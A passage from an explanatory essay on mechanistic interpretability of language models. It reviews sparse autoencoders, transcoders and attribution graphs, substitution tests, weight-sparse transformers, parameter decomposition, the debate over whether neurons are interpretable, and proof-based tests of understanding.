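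The sums are this simple because the researchers hold the difficult parts fixed. They copy the attention proportions from the original model's run on the same prompt, so the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last word but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". They also add error nodes, which make up the difference between the outputs of the transcoder and the real MLP. The resulting system matches the original exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

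*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

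In a second example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change the last word of the poem by changing these features, but only at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

These are some of the best explanations available of what a commercial model does on a given prompt. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in the successful cases, the findings "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model".

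A graph can also be wrong about the steps. A cross-layer feature can write to all later layers, so it can skip intermediate steps that the original model takes. In a toy network with a known multi-step circuit, the sparsity penalty can even be lower when the transcoder replaces this circuit with one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model, as they did with Texas.

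### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The construction criterion requires a model that works, and a substitution test comes closer to this than a collection of examples does. Researchers run the language model up to the point where they trained the SAE, replace the real activations *x* with the SAE's approximation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how much the loss rises. They often report the result as a share of the loss "recovered", compared with setting the activations to zero:

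$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

An SAE can get a high score even when using it makes the model much worse. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with the SAE's output raises it to 2.4. The SAE has then recovered 7.6 out of 8.0, or 95%. But a loss of 2.0 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.4 corresponds to about 11. If a tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by 0.2, the model with the SAE is only as good as one trained with a hundredth of the computation.

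The score also depends on how much zeroing raises the loss. If zeroing a less important part of the model raised it only to 2.4, an SAE with the same loss of 2.4 would score 0%.

Gao and colleagues reported both kinds of figure for GPT-4. Their SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They preferred the second figure, the same ratio Bushnaq proposed for rebuilt models. They explained that the first figure uses zeroing the whole residual stream as its baseline, which is so destructive that "even very poorly explaining the behavior can result in high scores".

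Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, found similar losses in Pythia 160M, which they compared with copies of the same model from earlier in its training. They replaced one MLP with a transcoder and, in a separate test, one layer's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction. The main published results are:

| Source | What the researchers replaced | Result |
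|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP activations of a one-layer transformer (4,096 features) | 79% of the MLP's contribution recovered |
| Bricken and colleagues | The same activations (131,072 features) | 94.5% recovered |
| Gao and colleagues | Residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 (16 million features) | As good as a model trained with 10% of the computation |
| Paulo and Belrose | One MLP in Pythia 160M (32,768 features) | As good as a copy trained on 25% of the data |
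| Paulo and Belrose | Residual stream at one layer of Pythia 160M | As good as a copy trained on about 10% of the data |
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs in an 18-layer model (up to 10 million features) | Same favourite next token on 50% of prompts |

The last row is the only one in which the researchers replaced parts of more than one layer at once, so errors in early layers could add to those in later ones. The 50% figure slightly understates the system's performance, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the easy cases in which the original model was over 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives the same figure. Even the system in the last row keeps all of the original model's attention layers.

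Everywhere else in the table, nearly the whole original model is still running. Its earlier parts compute *x*, the SAE compresses and re-expands it, and the later parts use the result. A perfect score would show that the SAE had lost nothing important, but not that anyone could have produced *x* without the trained model.

Perfect reconstruction also wouldn't show that the features meant anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, because it could have a separate feature for every possible vector. This would be a lookup table for activations, which the criterion already rules out unless the builder can say what each entry means.

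### Replacing a layer with English descriptions

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues proposed a stricter test that keeps only what people can put into words. The test is to describe each feature in a sentence, have a large language model predict the feature's strength on new text from that sentence alone, and run the model being studied on the predictions. They estimated that testing 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost at least $12,500, because the large language model would have to make a prediction for every feature at every token.

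Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a method that needs less compute. They described each feature with short runs of tokens that could include wildcards, much like Nguyen's counting rules, and a simple program used these to predict how strongly the feature would activate. The resulting model did better than one that uses only the previous word, and bigger SAEs with fewer active features gave better results. This is progress by the criterion, since a person can read the rules, but the model is still far from GPT-2.

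Paulo and Belrose carried out the version with English sentences on one MLP in Pythia 160M:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, of which exactly 32 could be active at a time.
2. A language model looked at texts on which each feature was active and described the feature in one sentence.
3. A second language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, read each description and a new text and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should respond to the last token.
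4. They rescaled the ratings so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
5. They kept the 32 highest values, passed them through the transcoder's decoder, and let the rest of Pythia run on the result.

When Paulo and Belrose predicted all the features from the sentences in this way, Pythia did only as well as a copy trained on 10% to 15% of the data. It did about as well with the MLP's output set to zero. When they predicted only some of the features, chosen at random, the result was worse than zeroing. Without the rescaling step, Pythia did about as well as a model that had barely been trained.

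The descriptions failed mainly because they were too vague. Even if Llama were right about 99% of inactive features, it would wrongly activate about 320 of them, ten times as many as can be active at once. Its actual accuracy was about 80%, so it wrongly activated over 6,500 features per token. A description such as "words related to food" can fit every example a person checks and still apply to thousands of tokens on which the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues mention a neuron that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" got a high score.

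The experiment was small, and a fairly weak model made the predictions. The rewritten model did outperform zeroing with a better estimate of how active each feature usually is, and Paulo and Belrose expected that more data would have helped. They had already made 327 million predictions and couldn't afford ten times as many. Even complete success would have replaced only half of one MLP. Training produced the transcoder's decoder and the rest of Pythia, and Llama is itself a language model that nobody fully understands.

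*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, in which one network turns an activation into text and another recovers the activation from the text alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the explanations become more informative as the reconstructions improve. Training the descriptions in this way removes one weakness of the earlier approach, which did not train them to carry enough information.

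But the text describes an activation that the original model has already computed. A builder could learn from it what the model represented at that moment, but not how to compute that representation from the prompt. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would generate explanations of what happens between two layers.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

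If SAE features show what a model has learned, an SAE should find much less in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to pick out the tokens that activated it.

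In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The reconstructions were similarly accurate. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "span" always produces a similar activation, an SAE can learn a "span" feature, and a language model will describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The usual scores didn't measure this difference.

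Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. Their SAE again found features for single words, but they couldn't make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap for small models, and it narrowed as the models grew. These results show that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned, but they don't show that features such as the Golden Gate Bridge are illusions.

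Two studies from 2026 randomised parts of the SAE instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones in substitution tests, and the gap was 3% to 8% when detecting a concept using five features. An SAE whose random directions could move only slightly during training matched fully trained ones in the substitution tests and sometimes beat them. An SAE can therefore get a good substitution score even if most of its directions are close to their random starting values.

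*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) is more favourable to SAEs. It applied six standard tests to an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model and to two sabotaged versions. One version had a shuffled decoder, so features had each other's directions. Three of the tests did not detect the wrong directions, because they only measure when a feature is active and not what it adds to the model. The other version, a random projection with the same number of active features, did much worse than the real SAE on all six tests, so the trained SAE is clearly better than chance in some respect.

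### Different lists from the same model

A builder would also want to know whether there is one correct list of features. Bricken and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they trained a second transformer from different random weights. Its SAE had an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first transformer's Arabic feature, and the correlation between the two DNA features was 0.92.

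But the list changes with the size of the SAE. When Bricken and colleagues allowed more features, broad ones split into narrower ones, and one of the larger SAEs had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no size is the right one. Larger SAEs contained features that smaller ones had missed, but the features in larger SAEs were not basic units either. When they trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves, it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". We would expect this if SAEs sometimes merge two features into one to reduce the penalty, as in the Arabic and DNA example.

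The criterion doesn't require a unique description, since people can write the same program in many ways. Several lists are a problem only if a researcher assumes one is the set of concepts the model really uses.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test of SAEs. The team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority and put more weight on usefulness.

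Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite when they had only a handful of examples of a concept. They compared SAE features with directions found by subtracting the average activations of one set of examples from those of another. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most didn't change the model's behaviour as intended, while the SAE features did. The two results are compatible because a probe needs people to know what they are looking for and to have plenty of examples, whereas an SAE can find something nobody thought to look for. One network that played the board game Othello had learned features meaning "mine" and "theirs", but researchers had searched it for "black" and "white".

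Defenders of the method also reply that it doesn't have to explain everything to be useful. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries people make with it. The Dallas and poem experiments support this view because they changed the original model's output in ways the researchers had predicted. Someone can accept this and still conclude that SAEs don't meet the construction criterion, which their developers never claimed they met.

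### What a builder would have

Suppose a builder has the full results for Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. For each feature, she has a direction, a set of texts that activate it, usually a label, and a way to test the effect of turning it up or down. This is much more than anyone had in 2022. She can check whether the model represents California while answering a question about Kobe Bryant, and sometimes change the answer.

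She can't tell from the list how the model gets from "Kobe Bryant" to "California". The encoder detects the California feature by applying a row of weights to activations that half of the model's layers have already computed. Most of the computation needed to recognise California happens in those layers. Transcoders imperfectly capture the MLPs' part of this computation, but they don't explain what determines which tokens the attention heads attend to. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that "pulling features out of superposition isn't enough" and lists attention as an unsolved problem.

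The labels are less informative than they seem, even about what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a Claude model that both respond to the word "green" and raise the probability of green-related words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red". Suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that feature mainly affects colour codes for web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

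The same researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect a given answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would give 0.5. When Claude saw only examples of text on which the features were active, it scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but typical descriptions of features are apparently of little use for predicting their effects, and information about connections helps.

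The list also comes from blind optimisation, in which people choose the number of features and the penalty, and gradient descent finds the features. The criterion allows ideas from any source, but a person must be able to read the list and then write down the weights without training. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't determine the thousands of numbers in the feature's direction, or those in its encoder weights, so the builder would have to copy them from the SAE.

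She also can't expect to complete the list by training larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in every layer of a model with their method would take much more computation than training the model took.

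## Do explanations of neurons and weights come closer?

A builder who has an SAE's list of features still has to work out what the model's own weights do. Some researchers therefore try to explain the weights and neurons directly. They either train a model whose weights are easier to read or look for a better way to read an ordinary model's weights.

### Transformers with most of their connections removed

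In the original transformer, each neuron reads all 512 numbers in the residual stream and writes to all 512, so it has 1,024 connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers that lack nearly all of these connections. After every step of gradient descent, their program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

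A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons. The researchers could also make the model wider without adding nonzero weights, which left more room to represent concepts separately.

They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well. When they froze the circuit and left everything else running, the model did much worse at the task.

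One task is to close a string. A string in Python can begin with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has to end with the same kind. The model does this as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
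3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 9 weights connecting 12 nodes (neurons and single channels of the residual stream or the attention head), and a builder could write it down herself. Suppose the attention score is 10 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions, and the second neuron is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. Softmax then gives the opening mark 99.9% of the attention, so the head's output is almost exactly +1 or −1, and one more weight converts it into a preference for the matching closing mark.

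A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A neuron-like channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this channel over all the tokens so far, whereas a programmer would count the brackets that are still open. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list has 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to wrongly treat the list as flat.

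The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. The prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label for each node, because it could have been wrong. The failure also distinguishes between versions of the construction criterion. A program that counted brackets correctly would have the model's ability, but a program would have to take the average to reproduce the model's mistakes.

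The researchers read three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. They are confident they know how the circuits work on the test tasks, but some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections its four main components have to the rest of the model. Someone building the whole model would also have to explain the other 32, and then the connections of every other component.

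In models of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 has thousands of times as many. The researchers call sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models.

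An explanation of a sparse model also does not explain GPT-4 or Claude, whose weights are not sparse. To connect the two kinds of model, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model before every attention layer and every MLP. A computation can then start in one model and continue in the other, and training penalises any change this makes to the ordinary model's predictions. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. Each bridge is itself a kind of SAE, so a builder would again have to check that the two models reach the same answers in the same way.

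### Dividing an ordinary model's weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from a model that somebody has already trained in the usual way. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a version of it developed at Goodfire, an American startup that specialises in interpretability. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

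$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T} + \Delta$$

A subcomponent looks for one pattern, *v*, in its input. It then adds a single vector, *u*, to the output, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. For example, this matrix is the sum of two subcomponents:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

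For the input (1, 1), the first subcomponent gives (4, 0) and the second gives (0, 0), so deleting the second would not change the result. For the input (1, −1), only the second matters. All four numbers in the matrix are used in both calculations, so looking at them one at a time reveals little.

There are many ways to split a matrix like this. The method searches for one in which as few subcomponents as possible matter on each input. A separate network learns to estimate which subcomponents the model needs for each token. The method tests these estimates by removing the other subcomponents, wholly or partly.

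The test has to cover many combinations of removals. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "all" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as unnecessary, although removing either alone would change the prediction. Braun and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of removals that the estimates allow, and train the decomposition until even this combination barely changes the model's output. Transcoders can take shortcuts, and they are not tested in this way.

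Attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition had already recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Researchers had also used the stochastic method to find induction heads in a small transformer and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2. Braun and colleagues applied a new version to every layer of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. For a given number of active pieces, it reproduced the model's output better than transcoders did under standard training, and the pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The pieces also split into near-duplicates less often as their total number grew.

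The method also works on attention, which SAEs and transcoders mostly leave unexplained. Some subcomponents spanned several attention heads that together performed a single function, so someone studying each head separately would have missed them.

As a final test, Braun and colleagues edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the model changed as they intended. For this one behaviour, they understood the weights well enough to rewrite them. Someone with only labels for activations could have made the model more or less likely to predict emoticons, but would not have known which weights to edit.

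Because the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the model's real weights, anyone with the complete list could reassemble the model without training it. But this would only be copying unless they could also say what each piece detects and why it adds what it adds. The pieces came from gradient descent, and nobody has published an explanation of all of them, even for this small model. Such an explanation would be in the form a builder needs, since it would refer to weights they could write into a file.

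### The neuron for cats and cars

Neurons are the most obvious parts of a network to explain, but many researchers had given up on them because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2020, researchers including Nick Cammarata published a famous example from InceptionV1, the vision network with the curve detectors. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

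In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and most of the field had misread such examples. When he looked again for one thing the pictures might have in common, he saw that the neuron responds to V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activation the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

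His general explanation for neurons that seem to have several jobs is "recursive generalization". As training goes on, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who had watched it develop would see how "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected, which isn't apparent from the finished neuron alone.

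Under superposition, by contrast, the things that share a neuron don't need to have anything in common. Cammarata tested this by training versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller networks had broader categories rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. He attributes the confusing neurons in the original network's last layer to its architecture. After he made some standard improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

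He then turned to language models. Neurons in many current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counted each side, or "pole", separately.

| Network | Year of the estimate | What Cammarata counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons he and his colleagues could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
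| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles he does not yet understand | 2–4% |

The second figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% must be due to better tools, which now include AI agents, or to a more generous standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, warned against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%, since both the models and the measures differ.

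### How loose may a description be?

Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic breakthrough, but specialists were more reserved. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of the essay's examples still looked like neurons with several meanings. Yudkowsky replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, though Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had become slightly less pessimistic.

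Cammarata had already conceded part of Nanda's point. He calls the audit preliminary, and says the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included an overall figure only because early readers wanted one, and doesn't think much depends on it. He thinks the reason a neuron responds to several things matters more. A researcher can study the neuron as it is if those things are related, but would have to separate them first if the mixture is arbitrary.

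In his experience, most apparent mixtures make sense on closer inspection. One neuron in a frontier model responded mainly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in an encoded format. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr", and the Bengali turned out to fit the pattern too.

A determined person can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, and suggests that they are all made in Italy. For a real neuron, such a description might be a discovery or just an ingenious guess. We can find out by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to something new.

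Goodfire reported such tests on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model from the same family. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. An ingenious but wrong description would be unlikely to pass this last test.

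The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because false alarms can outnumber correct answers, as they did when Paulo and Belrose ran Pythia on descriptions of features. If a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, a judge that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage would pick out 95 of the 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a form of the substitution test. They switched off a neuron, measured the damage, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. But the rest of the model ran normally, so errors could not add up across thousands of simulated neurons.

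They focused on strong activations because removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Even this increase may not be negligible. For the model in the earlier example, which had a loss of 2.0, it would be equivalent to losing about half of the training computation. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really have several unrelated meanings, which is a more modest claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay.

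### From what a neuron responds to, to what it does

A description such as "responds to V shapes" covers a neuron's input but not its effect, which comes through the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in prompts that look unrelated, such as one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

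Evidence from neurons' outputs supports Cammarata's view that neurons are cleaner than they seemed. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", meaning that they let some information through and block the rest.

Knowing the input and the output of every neuron would still leave out how they work together. Suppose neuron A detects pointed objects, neuron B detects socks, and a neuron in the next layer computes

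$$C = \max(0,\; A + B - t)$$

If A and B are each 1 when active and *t* is 1.5, C is active only when a pointed object and a sock appear together. If *t* is 0.5, either is enough. A and B have the same labels in both cases, so someone who knew only the labels could not write C. In a real model, C would have a different weight for each of thousands of neurons, as well as for everything the attention heads added.

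Nanda raised this worry with a deliberately silly example about the same two neurons. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with the one for socks. The problem is real, though, because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and nobody can check what each pair does, let alone each larger group. So even if every neuron has a harmless label, the model as a whole may not be harmless.

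Cammarata expects the problem to get easier with progress. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. He thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. He calls the further claim that this might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative".

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. They also repeated the experiment on state capitals that Lindsey and colleagues had run with transcoders. Small sets of neurons carried out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. The method needed no second network such as a transcoder, so the explanations used the model's own neurons.

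Facts seem to involve larger groups of neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In a second report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do. They also used single neurons to detect harmful text, usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering and detection are useful, but people can do them without knowing how the neurons produce a whole answer.

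*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for groups of neurons that work together, with no function specified beforehand. Removing a group must change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers must leave the prediction largely intact. One group of six neurons passed both tests, with four others that are always active kept alongside it. With every other MLP neuron in six layers removed, the median KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.053. That is slightly more than the 0.03 in the earlier example, where a rebuilt model swapped the probabilities of "all" and "the".

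A person could write down ten neurons with all their weights. But the attention heads and the remaining layers still come from the trained model, and the ten neurons cover only one kind of prediction. For many prompts, the search found no such group, either because it missed one or because the model spreads the computation across too many neurons.

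## What other tests of understanding are there?

The group of six neurons passed two tests that didn't require anyone to build a model. Most researchers judge explanations in similar ways, by checking whether an explanation lets people predict a model's output, prove how often the model is right, change the model as intended or catch it misbehaving. Being able to build a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing these tests.

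### Predicting the output

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to a prediction in a reasonable time. Without the time limit, every neural network would be simulatable. The counted table is simulatable because a person can find a probability by looking at one cell. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about eight years for one token.

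Other researchers measure simulatability by showing people a model, or an explanation of it, and asking them to guess its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues did this with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using simple formulas that estimated New York apartment prices. People guessed the output best when they could see the formula and it used only a few facts about the apartment. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. So predicting a model's output and spotting its errors are different skills, even when the model is a simple formula.

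Most people can predict that a chat assistant will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, without knowing anything about transformers. Conversely, Deep Blue's engineers knew what every part of it was for and could have built another one, but they could not have predicted its moves in their heads. If they could, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

### Proving how often a model is right

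A stricter test is whether an explanation of a network can be turned into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They score the proof by how much computation it takes to check and how close this lower bound is to the real accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

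"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works, so a proof has to be shorter than that to be evidence of understanding.

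The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified version shows how this shortens the proof. If the largest number's attention score is at least 5 higher than any other number's, softmax gives it at least *e*<sup>5</sup>/(*e*<sup>5</sup> + 3), or 98% of the attention, whatever the other three numbers are. Finding out where this holds only requires comparing the scores of 2,016 pairs of numbers, instead of running millions of lists. But if the scores of 40 and 41 are only 0.5 apart, the guaranteed share for a list of 41 and three 40s is just 35%. The network may still answer correctly, but this argument can't prove that it will, so the bound falls.

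Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small, seemingly random errors left over after the researchers had described the regular part of a matrix. A proof has to allow for all of these errors having the same sign. A hundred random errors of 0.1 would typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. In a deep network, each layer would pass such worst cases on to the next.

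The test can expose gaps in an explanation that looks complete. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu and colleagues, who reconciled the two accounts of networks that combine rearrangements, tried to turn each account into a proof. Neither was enough to guarantee any useful level of accuracy. Their own fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, and checking the proof was three times faster than trying every input.

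Both earlier accounts describe a method a programmer could use to write such a network by hand, so someone could meet the weak version of the construction criterion and still be unable to prove anything about the trained networks. Conversely, automatic verification programs can prove that no small change to a particular photograph will alter a network's label for it. They do this by calculating limits on every neuron's activation, and the proof doesn't show how to build the network.

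### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, gives up the certainty of a proof but still wants the answer to come from the network's structure. It wants to estimate how a network behaves on average, for example how often it answers correctly. The usual way to find out is to run the network on *N* random inputs and take the average. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed using this as the standard to beat. For the same amount of computation as *N* runs, an estimate from the network's structure should have an error no larger than sampling would:

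$$\text{average squared error} \le \frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always makes this possible. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, but not much longer.

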